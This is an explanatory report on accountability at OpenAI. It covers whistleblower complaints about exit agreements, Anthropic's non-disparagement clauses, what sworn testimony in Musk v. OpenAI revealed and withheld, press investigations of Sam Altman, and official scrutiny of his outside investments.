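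The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of four violations. According to Whistleblower Network News, they alleged in the letter that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements had to stay secret even though they were unlawful. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) also reported the fourth allegation, that staff had to give up their right to whistleblower compensation. The SEC pays people whose tips lead to large penalties, partly because they may be risking their careers.

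The General Release that Vox published supports some of these allegations better than others. Its fifth section allowed employees to give information to "any state or federal agency", which weakens the claim that OpenAI forbade such reports. However, the whistleblowers had submitted several agreements, and others may have lacked that sentence. The release also had employees waive, in two places, any money they might receive from an agency's case, so OpenAI tried to remove the reward for reporting it. A nervous reader might also have missed the exception, which appeared nine sections before the ban on criticism.

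OpenAI had already begun to drop the non-disparagement clauses, but the whistleblowers argued that correcting the agreements was not enough. They cited the SEC's first case of this kind, in which the agency penalized the engineering company KBR in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact the employees who had signed. They also cited J.P. Morgan, which agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million for breaking the same rule.

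The SEC normally keeps an investigation confidential unless it brings a case, so outsiders have little way to follow a complaint like this one. Even Grassley (2024) had to ask OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and what had come of each. In the same letter, addressed to Altman and dated 1 August, he requested the revised agreements and asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. He set a deadline of 15 August.

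### Anthropic's severance agreements

Other developers have also used such terms. Google DeepMind has had a lifetime ban on criticism, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, has acknowledged using non-disparagement clauses.

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic had decided that using them routinely conflicted with its mission and had been removing them since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who raised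 safety concerns.

McCandlish also said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Habryka objected that the agreements he knew of clearly forbade it. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements and meant only that everyone was now free to mention them.

Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed one. He had no equity to lose. He received a cash payment, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to advise him. The ban was mutual and did not apply to disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects. But he also had to keep secret the agreement's existence and the circumstances that led to his departure. Anthropic released him from both obligations when he asked. He then said he had little to criticise, and that his biggest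 concern was the company's willingness to advance AI capabilities and intensify competition.

Nanda had also signed the "Right to Warn" letter, which listed him as a former Anthropic employee and called for an end to bans on criticism over AI risks. Readers could not have known that he was under a ban himself. His favourable view of Anthropic became better evidence once he was free to criticise the company.

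Anthropic's terms put much less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI's did. Those who refused Anthropic's offer gave up a payment they had not yet earned, while those who refused OpenAI's believed they might lose years of past pay. But a secret ban misleads outsiders whatever the company gave in exchange. Ines would misread Karl's silence just as badly if he had signed for a modest severance payment.

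### What a company can fairly ask of a leaver

AI companies have secrets worth protecting. A researcher may know how to train a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or how to get around its safeguards, and colleagues expect their medical leave and complaints to stay private. "Right to Warn" accepted that trade secrets deserve protection. But a company can define confidential information too broadly. OpenAI's definition included "policies", "practices" and "philosophies", which could cover almost any account of how an executive ran the company.

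A company can also reasonably pay departing employees to release their legal claims. Defending even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and many employees would rather have money now than an uncertain case later. The exchange is fair if the company offers something new and the employee has time to get advice. OpenAI offered employees only what they had already earned and gave them a week to decide. Keeping the size of a settlement secret is easier to defend, since other departing employees might otherwise demand the same amount even though their circumstances differ.

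The best argument for a non-disparagement clause is that a company often cannot answer a former employee's criticism. Suppose it dismisses a manager after complaints from two junior colleagues, and he tells reporters that he lost his job for raising safety concerns. The company could rebut this only by revealing the complaints, which might expose the colleagues and invite a lawsuit. But defamation law already gives it a remedy if he tells damaging lies, so the clause mainly adds a ban on true statements and honest opinions. A company that still wants one could limit it to a year or two, make it mutual, and exempt statements about safety or senior executives' honesty. It has much less reason to hide that the clause exists, since disclosing it would not reveal a trade secret or a colleague's complaint.

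## What sworn testimony in Musk v. OpenAI revealed and withheld

After May 2024, OpenAI's former staff could criticise Altman more freely, but their confidentiality agreements still covered most of what they had seen. Elon Musk's lawsuit got past those agreements because a court can order people to hand over documents and answer questions. Much of the best public evidence about OpenAI's leaders comes from this case, although lawyers gathered it to win a dispute between business rivals.

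Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves and breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a moneymaking business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit, and the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. By the time he sued, Musk had his own competing AI company, xAI.

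None of these claims was about Altman's dismissal in 2023. Musk's lawyers wanted evidence about it because Musk argued that the directors had noticed the same deceptive conduct he was complaining about, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains.

### From private files to open court

Before the testimony, in July 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over its documents on Altman's firing. He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) adds that Musk had to produce documents too, to show that the contract he relied on existed.

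Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, then questioned him about a 2017 entry in his private journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Without legal compulsion, Brockman would hardly have given his journal to a journalist, and he could have walked out of an interview. The entry is good evidence that he was thinking about money in 2017, but much weaker evidence that he deceived anyone, since a founder can want to be rich and still believe in the mission.

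Depositions take place in private and normally last no more than seven hours. They let lawyers find out what a witness knows and get the answers on record, so that they can spot any change in the witness's account at trial. A protective order, which sets the judge's rules for handling confidential material, can limit who reads the transcript. Sutskever's lawyers designated his deposition "attorneys' eyes only" at the start.

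That label becomes harder to defend once someone files the material with the court. Townsend (2024), in *McMillian v. X Corp. Motion to intervene and unseal*, quotes the strict standard that federal courts in California apply to papers closely tied to the merits of a case. Anyone seeking secrecy must give compelling reasons that "outweigh the general history of access and the public policies favoring disclosure". In March 2026 the judge in Musk's case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected most of the parties' requests to seal one group of filings and let Musk redact a single sentence. She also let Microsoft seal parts of an expert's deposition that touched on family litigation. Sealing need not be permanent either. *Anoke v. Twitter Order* (2024), from the same federal district, notes that a court can modify a protective order even after the parties have settled.

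Because of these rules, the public could read parts of Sutskever's deposition months before a jury heard from him. Witnesses could be questioned live only because Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026 to throw out the charitable trust claim, although she found the evidence unclear. OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

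The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California offered a live audio stream from 4 May but banned recording it, according to its *Musk v. Altman trial* page. Musk had testified the week before, so people outside the courtroom had to rely on reporters for what he said. Murati appeared only by video deposition, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, so lawyers could not ask her about anything that had come up since she recorded it.

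Evidence from one lawsuit can also help plaintiffs in another. Brockman's journal came to light in Musk's case, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) reports that a judge hearing copyright claims against OpenAI then ordered the company to produce it in that litigation too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that three days after Musk's trial ended, the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

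### Why an NDA does not excuse a witness

An NDA is a contract between private parties, who cannot agree to deprive a court of evidence. A person who has signed one must still ordinarily comply with a subpoena, a court-backed demand for testimony or documents, or risk punishment for contempt. If the company sued the witness for complying, it would normally lose, but it can ask the judge to restrict who sees its trade secrets. Legal privilege, unlike an NDA, entitles a witness to withhold communications between lawyer and client.

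OpenAI's old exit agreement allowed for this but required prompt notice. The notice gave OpenAI time to ask a judge for limits, but it also revealed to the company who was about to testify.

Suppose a shareholder sues the company that employed Ruth, the head of testing who saw her chief executive give the board misleading slides. If the shareholder's lawyers subpoena Ruth, she has to describe the meeting despite her NDA. But if she calls them first and offers the slides, the company can accuse her of breach of contract because nobody compelled her. A cautious insider therefore waits for a subpoena, which may never arrive if the lawyers don't know she has anything to tell them.

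Testifying has another advantage for Ruth. US law generally protects witnesses from defamation suits over relevant testimony, but it does not extend that protection to interviews or posts on X.

### What Sutskever's lawyers held back

Sutskever wrote the case against Altman, and his deposition is his fullest account of it. The deposition also has large gaps, most of them caused by his own lawyer, Simona Agnolucci.

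When Molo asked what Sutskever's OpenAI equity was worth, Sutskever's attorney told him not to give a number, and he replied, "I'll do what my attorney tells me to." He would confirm only that he still had a financial interest in the company and that its value had risen since he left. Near the end of the testimony, Molo asked whether he had any reason other than his lawyer's instructions for not disclosing the details, and Sutskever said no.

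Federal rules let a lawyer block an answer for only a few reasons, chiefly to protect a privilege or to enforce a limit the court has set. Otherwise the lawyer objects for the record and the witness answers anyway. Agnolucci's grounds were relevance and financial privacy. Molo argued that a witness's stake in a defendant bears directly on bias, and on 17 October 2025 Hixson ordered a second deposition on the subject. *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that Hixson dismissed the privacy argument.

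The same order covered the memo about Brockman that Sutskever had sent to the directors along with the one about Altman. Agnolucci said that various lawyers had copies, but she would not let Sutskever repeat what his own lawyers had told him about who they were. She also said that Musk's team had known of the memo for some time and never asked for it. Hixson sided with Musk, because all the public knew about the memo was that it was "self-deleting", and his lawyers had no reason to think that a copy survived. (The summary in MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) mistakenly names Brockman as its author.)

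Sutskever resisted the order. He called it "clearly erroneous" and an invasion of his constitutional right to financial privacy, and offered to let Musk's lawyers review the memo under strict confidentiality and to sit for a narrowly limited second deposition. Musk asked for contempt proceedings. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Hixson declined because he had set no firm deadline, and that he then set one for 5 November. Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order to produce the memo on 31 October, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025), and told Sutskever to "exercise more restraint". Her ruling entitled Musk's lawyers to the memo but did not require anyone to publish it.

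The value of the stake did become public when Sutskever told the jury on 11 May 2026 that it had been worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and was now worth about $7 billion.

Sutskever had a strong financial reason to protect OpenAI, because a win for Musk could have cut the value of his shares. His testimony that he had believed Altman was a habitual liar deserves more weight because it went against that interest. His statement that he had no reason to doubt the independence of the directors who oversaw the WilmerHale review deserves a little less, because it served that interest. He also runs a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion. It might gain from Altman's embarrassment, but far less directly than his shares would lose value from a defeat for OpenAI.

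Agnolucci at first refused to let Sutskever say who was paying his legal fees, then changed her mind. He said he had received no bills and thought OpenAI was probably paying, "because I don't know who else it would be." He also said that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire his lawyers. Companies often pay for lawyers when former directors and executives have to testify about their old jobs, and professional rules require those lawyers to serve the witness, whoever pays. Agnolucci also obstructed OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, complaining that her questions about the memo were "bordering on harassing the witness". Agnolucci seems to have been trying to limit what her client said to anybody, which is a common aim for a witness's lawyer. If OpenAI was paying, that is still a reason to be cautious about answers that favoured it.

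The public transcript is also missing pages, skipping from page 132 to 166 and from 169 to 300. Lawyers usually file only the pages they need for a particular motion, so outsiders tend to see the passages that one side found useful.

Objections interfered with a deposition in the copyright litigation, as they had with Sutskever's. The judge found that an employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf was not properly prepared, and that a pattern of objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning.

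### How the rivals chose the questions

Molo asked Sutskever what the Altman memo said, whether he had believed it and what he had wanted the directors to do. Eddy asked where each claim had come from and whether Sutskever had checked it. Together they gave a far better picture of the memo than either would have alone, but neither had much need to establish whether each claim was true. OpenAI could presumably have checked its own records to see whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review, but Eddy only needed to show that Sutskever had made a serious accusation without knowing whether it was true.

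Eddy also asked about Toner's links to people connected with Anthropic. Sutskever described a proposal, made the weekend after Altman's removal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He had opposed it and did not know which side had approached the other. The talks were important new information about how the directors had handled the crisis, but OpenAI could also use them to suggest that the directors who dismissed Altman were too friendly with a competitor.

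Musk had a competitor's motives too. In closing arguments, his lawyers attacked Altman's credibility, and OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that Musk was trying to hurt a rival, Law360 reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, were each planning a huge public share offering. Both companies therefore had reasons to care about their reputations as well as the verdict.

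Each side also asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to keep evidence from the jury. The court ruled on these requests in the same March 2026 order that excluded the WilmerHale findings.

| Evidence | Who wanted it out | The judge's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The *Wall Street Journal*'s account of Altman's removal, and testimony quoting it | OpenAI | Out, as hearsay |
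| A former OpenAI executive's 2024 posts on why he left | OpenAI | Out, as hearsay |
| An *Economist* article by Toner and McCauley | OpenAI | Lawyers could use testimony about it, since the two women wrote it |
| The decisions of two state attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring | Musk | Out, though witnesses could mention the negotiations |
| Musk's involvement in xAI | Musk | In, because his credibility and incentives were "directly at issue" |

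The hearsay rulings made sense for a trial, because nobody could cross-examine the *Journal*'s anonymous sources. But they kept the jury from considering some allegations about Altman that the newspaper's readers had seen.

### A verdict about dates

The case had already moved away from the question of Altman's honesty by the time the jury sat. Two days before the trial opened, Musk dropped his fraud claims, which would have required proof that he himself was deliberately deceived, not that OpenAI's directors were. Berg (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that both sides had also agreed that the jury would only advise the judge.

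On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding that day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The verdict form had eight questions, and the jurors answered only the two about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Altman had lied to anyone. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that only two questions needed answers, but it still describes the verdict as a finding that OpenAI and its leaders did not breach the trust.

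International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and that the jury found any harm to Musk had come before them. All three dates fall more than a year before the directors dismissed Altman, so the jurors could reach their verdict without forming any view of what he had told the board. Musk had testified that he knew of early plans for a for-profit company but that Altman reassured him. The verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Musk's account of that conversation.

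Both sides described the case in terms that the verdict does not support. Musk called the outcome a technicality and wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit a contrivance meant to sabotage a competitor.

Musk promised to appeal, but part of the case was still open, and a party usually has to wait for a final judgment on all claims. On 19 May he asked Gonzalez Rogers to enter a separate judgment on the claims she had dismissed. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary, reported that by mid-August she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. An appeal reported in July came from xAI, in a separate lawsuit over trade secrets. If Musk does appeal, he will have to persuade a higher court to overturn a finding of fact, which such courts seldom do, and a win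 would probably send the undecided questions back for trial.

The rest of the case consists mostly of competition law claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute* (2026) reports that on 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate. Mediation is confidential, and Proctor has to tell the court only whether it took place and whether it resolved the dispute. A settlement could end the case without another witness testifying in court.

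### Slow, expensive and under oath

Sutskever gave his deposition nearly two years after he voted to remove Altman, and the jury heard him two and a half years after the vote. By then, employees had chosen a side and the new board had restored Altman's seat. Memories had also faded. When Molo asked Sutskever whether he had resigned in May 2024, he answered, "I don't remember, but it sounds within the range." Messages and diary entries written at the time avoid this problem, which is one reason to trust them over recollections when the two conflict.

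Few people could pay for a case like this. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* lists twelve law firms. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* (2025) reports on a two-page order from July 2025, in which Gonzalez Rogers struck out 16 of OpenAI's defences and rebuked both sides for over-litigating. An engineer who lost her job after accusing an executive of lying could not fund years of litigation, even if she had not signed away her claims in an exit agreement. Musk was rich enough to do so, and he had a commercial reason to persist because he ran a competitor.

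Lying under oath is a crime that carries up to five years in a US federal prison. But prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges over testimony in civil cases, and they have to prove that the witness knew the statement was false and that the statement mattered to the case. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury. "I don't remember" is also very hard to disprove. Musk and Joshua Achiam contradicted each other about the insult Achiam described, and the verdict did not settle which of them was right.

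Opposing lawyers probably deter false testimony more than the threat of prison does. A witness cannot be sure which messages the lawyers have found, and their job is to notice when an answer does not match those messages. An anonymous source talking to a reporter faces no such examination. Eddy had the memo in front of her when she got Sutskever to concede that he had relied on secondhand knowledge.

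## Press investigations of Altman and the official inquiries that followed

On 6 April 2026, three weeks before Musk's case went to trial, the *New Yorker* published a 16,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Ten days later the *Wall Street Journal* described how Altman had tried to involve OpenAI with companies in which he had personally invested. Some officials, unlike reporters, can compel people to produce documents or testify. By mid-May a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general had taken up the *Journal*'s story.

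### The *New Yorker* investigation

Farrow wrote on X, in a thread reproduced in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, that he had spent a year and a half on the story. He said that he and Marantz had interviewed more than 100 people, read previously undisclosed internal memos, and obtained over 200 pages of documents relating to one of Altman's close colleagues. The memos were Sutskever's, and the documents, according to Tech Brew, were notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic.

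Amodei's notes describe a dispute over Microsoft's 2019 investment. He wanted OpenAI's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause, under which the company would stop competing with any developer that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and help it instead. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft could veto such a merger. He also wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The deal's written terms could confirm the veto. The remark about Altman is an opinion, but Amodei recorded it before he had a competing company to promote.

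The article also examined OpenAI's mid-2023 promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling very powerful AI. The *New Yorker* reported that the team got only 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. When the reporters asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told them the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Neither reply disputes the computing figure, which OpenAI could check in its own records.

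In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said critics inside OpenAI alleged that its leaders had considered selling future AI to the highest international bidder, which would have set the United States, China and Russia against one another. Some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time, and Farrow said that nothing came of it. Marantz added that OpenAI also said in its defence that it had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it.

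Marantz said that Sutskever's memos contained no "smoking gun", and that the case against Altman rested on a pattern of behaviour. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some examples were trivial. Colleagues remembered that Altman had apparently claimed to have been a champion table tennis player, but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman said it was probably a joke. More serious examples included allegations that he had hidden some of his financial interests.

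Readers can reasonably disagree about how much the accumulated evidence proves. The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) found "very little new" in the article. A commenter in a discussion with Farrow on the forum Hacker News said the evidence had made them like Altman more, because he seemed to be making difficult decisions under pressure. Farrow told WNYC that he had not come to see Altman as a villain, and that Altman often believed what he was saying at the time.

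Altman told the reporters that he was averse to conflict and had long been a people pleaser, but that he had changed. A few days after publication, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. Nobody was hurt. In a blog post about the attack, he mentioned an "incendiary" article and, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*, admitted past mistakes. An editor at Transformer objected that he had implied critical journalism was responsible for the attack. Altman then said he regretted some of his wording, The Spokesman-Review reported.

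### How reporters test anonymous claims

Nobody cross-examines an anonymous source, so reporters have to test the source's claims themselves. They look for documents from the time, or for several people who each had their own access to the event. They should also put the claim to the person accused, who may have an explanation or a record that contradicts it. Farrow and Marantz spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, including during the final fact-checking. OpenAI's directors had not given him a chance to respond to their claims in 2023.

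The reporters also looked again at Altman's departure from Y Combinator, which Sutskever's memo had described at third hand. According to a passage that a commenter copied into the Hacker News thread, several partners had complained to Paul Graham about Altman by 2018. Graham and his wife and co-founder, Jessica Livingston, then apparently had a frank talk with Altman. Afterwards Graham started telling people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him, and Graham has said the same. These accounts could all be true if Altman agreed under pressure to leave, a possibility the memo left out.

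Farrow said that close to a dozen government officials, investors and rivals had called him with damaging rumours about Altman's private life, and that many people in the industry treated these as common knowledge. After months of checking, he and Marantz found no evidence for the most serious of them. Farrow said that some of the material came from Musk's intermediaries, and that Musk had paid some of them. Musk declined an interview, but intermediaries responded during fact-checking.

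The reporters' restraint with the rumours gives some reason to trust the rest of the article, since anyone who only wanted to damage Altman could have made much more of them.

Even so, readers cannot tell from the figure of 100 interviews how many people witnessed any one event. Farrow told WNYC about a meeting at which Altman accused Amodei and Amodei's sister, who also worked at OpenAI, of working against him. Altman named another executive as his source. When that executive came in and denied saying it, Altman denied naming him. Farrow attributed this account to "someone there". Two of the people in the room have since left to run a competitor, and readers cannot tell whether the account came from one of them or from someone with less at stake.

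The wording of an attribution can also hide how a source knows something. According to the Hacker News thread, the article said that Altman had told Murati his allies were "going all out" to damage her reputation. It credited this to "someone with knowledge of the conversation" and noted in parentheses that Altman did not recall it. A commenter asked whether the less prominent placing of these words was a sign of the reporters' confidence. Readers can't safely assume so, because "knowledge of the conversation" might describe a person who took part in it or one who heard about it a week later. The reporters know which, and presumably weighed the claim accordingly, but they can't explain their reasoning without helping people identify the source.

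Amodei, Sutskever and Murati all now lead companies that compete with OpenAI. Their old memos and notes are less suspect than anything they might say today, but whoever gave documents to the reporters could choose which ones to share.

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published the "OpenAI Files", a website about the company's leadership, governance and culture that drew mainly on news reports, court papers and other public documents. The site is a convenient guide to the allegations, but the groups that chose its material were campaigning for changes at OpenAI. Where the site repeats an allegation from a newspaper it cites, the two count as a single source.

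### Altman's stake in OpenAI's possible partners

The *Journal* investigated whether Altman stood to gain from deals he proposed for OpenAI. That question is narrower than whether he was honest, and contracts and share registers often contain the answer.

Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him $66,000 in 2024. Much of his wealth is in other companies. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) reports, citing the *Journal*, that he has stakes in hundreds of startups, some of which have made deals with OpenAI. In 2023, some of the directors who voted to remove him thought he had disclosed too little for them to tell how he might benefit from such deals. The new board created an audit committee and tightened its conflict-of-interest rules, but did not publish the details.

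The largest example was Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had been a shareholder since 2014. It was running short of cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round. The proposed price would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

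An invented case shows why the valuation matters. Nadia runs an AI company and owns a tenth of a $5 billion fusion startup. Her company provides half of a $1 billion investment that values the startup at $34 billion before the new money and $35 billion after.

Before: 10% × $5 billion = $0.5 billion

After: 10% × $34 billion = $3.4 billion

Nadia has gained $2.9 billion on paper, nearly six times what her company invested. She may be able to use the gain without selling anything, because a bank will lend more against more valuable shares. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a line of credit with JPMorgan and used it to make more investments.

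OpenAI decided not to invest in Helion but agreed on the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from the company by 2035. Helion has since cited that contract to possible investors. Altman took no part in the formal decision and left Helion's board in March 2026.

The *Journal* also reported that in the summer of 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket company, and suggested that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-implant startup that Altman had helped set up. He sits on its board but holds no equity.

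Taylor answered the criticism under oath on 11 May, while Musk's case was before the jury. He testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to a *Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times. The *Journal* also reported that Altman had recused himself from recent discussions about a deal with Helion. Taylor knows firsthand what Altman has told the board since November 2023, but he cannot rule out interests that Altman never mentioned. His testimony doesn't contradict the earlier directors, because their complaints were about the years before he joined.

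Taylor had a reason to defend arrangements his own board had made. But according to The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*, some shareholders had privately suggested him as Altman's replacement, so he was supporting someone he might have replaced.

Altman recused himself from the final decision, but he had already proposed the investment, and the employees who assessed it knew what their chief executive wanted. Several of them doubted that Helion's technology would work. OpenAI's refusal to invest is better evidence than his recusal that its safeguards worked.

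Some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried that their messages might become evidence in a lawsuit. Discovery in Musk's case had revealed years of private messages, but the prospect of discovery can also deter people from recording the doubts that would be most useful to a future investigator.

### The letters to OpenAI and the SEC

Farrow and Marantz discussed their article with the law professor Kate Klonick on a *Lawfare* podcast episode, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The three ended by asking whether any of the legal issues raised could stop or correct OpenAI's course. The officials who acted over the next few weeks focused on Altman's investments.

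On 8 May James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman. The committee was investigating whether people were using nonprofits' money to inflate the value of startups in which executives or directors held stakes. Comer requested a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, or another officer who oversaw the audit committee's work on conflicts. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and the company's conflict-of-interest policies, and set a deadline of 22 May.

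The letter did not ask Altman to testify. It also did not directly request the records of the Helion proposal, so OpenAI could have complied by explaining its rules without showing how it had applied them. Compliance was also voluntary. The committee can issue subpoenas, and the House can refer anyone who defies a subpoena for prosecution, but the committee cannot fine a company or dismiss an executive.

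Every fact about Altman in the letter came from published sources, mainly the *Journal* and a Reuters report on Brockman's testimony. Brockman had disclosed in court that he held stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a share of Altman's family fund. The committee had not yet investigated these claims, although its letterhead may make them look like official findings. Comer also overstated one of them. The *Journal* had reported that directors were uneasy about how little they knew of Altman's investments. Comer wrote that this was why they had asked him to step down, although Toner and McCauley gave several other reasons under oath.

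Four days later, a group of state attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair. The *Journal* story named six states, but the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists ten: Montana, which led the effort, West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked for especially strict scrutiny of any documents OpenAI filed to go public. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they wanted conflicts of interest, important business relationships and executives' transactions disclosed publicly. They also asked the SEC for more details about Altman's removal in 2023. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg Law's request for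 comment.

The attorneys general mainly argued that state pension funds would become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, whatever their managers thought of Altman, because a company that large would quickly join the stock indexes that many funds copy. They also argued that Altman would lose little if OpenAI did badly, because he owned no direct equity. That is a fair point about incentives, but it does not show that he has sacrificed OpenAI's interests to his own.

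The SEC can question a company about its filing, delay the sale of shares until it gets satisfactory answers, and bring a case if the company misleads investors. But it reviews only whether a company has told investors enough, and doesn't judge whether the chief executive is fit for the job. The attorneys general wrote that the SEC "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after a listing. The agency could insist that OpenAI disclose Altman's conflicts, but it has no general power to make him sell his stakes.

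Politics may have influenced both letters. All the officials were Republicans, and Comer had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency. Musk's critics say that he and other competitors are trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. But Altman is also an ally of President Trump, and the officials' motives would not change what is in the contracts and board minutes.

Neither letter appears to have led to a published finding. The committee could receive its briefing in private, and the SEC normally releases its correspondence about a filing only after finishing its review.

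A larger investigation of OpenAI, which became public in June, is separate from these requests and is not about Altman's investments. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that 42 state attorneys general were examining user safety, data practices and the protection of children. New York served OpenAI with a subpoena, which obliges the company to respond. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously. The investigation may bring out internal documents.

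### What a stock market listing would make public

To sell shares to the public, a US company files a registration statement called an S-1. The SEC's rules have long required it to describe any deal worth more than $120,000 in which an executive, a director or a close relative of either has a material interest, whether the company's deal is with that person or with another business. The filing normally covers about three years of deals, plus any currently proposed, and must describe how the company decides whether to approve them.

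These rules would bring out some of what the *Journal* reported, but leave a good deal to OpenAI's discretion.

| Subject | Would OpenAI probably have to disclose it? |
|---|---|
| The right to buy power from Helion | Yes, if Altman's interest in the deal is material |
| The audit committee's policy on insiders' deals | Yes, at least in outline |
| The rejected $500 million investment in Helion | Probably not, because no deal took place |
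| The talks with Stoke Space | Probably not, if they have ended |
| The investment in Merge Labs | Unclear, because a board seat alone does not normally count as a material interest |
| Altman's stakes in companies that do no business with OpenAI | No |
| What the directors believed Altman had lied about in 2023 | Only if investors would need it to understand the company |

An S-1 would be more useful than a press statement because Altman and most of the directors would have to sign it, and investors could sue them over a serious falsehood or omission. So OpenAI's lawyers would have reason to question Altman closely about his holdings. But the filing would include little about how he treats colleagues, and it might omit the rejected Helion proposal, which worried employees most.

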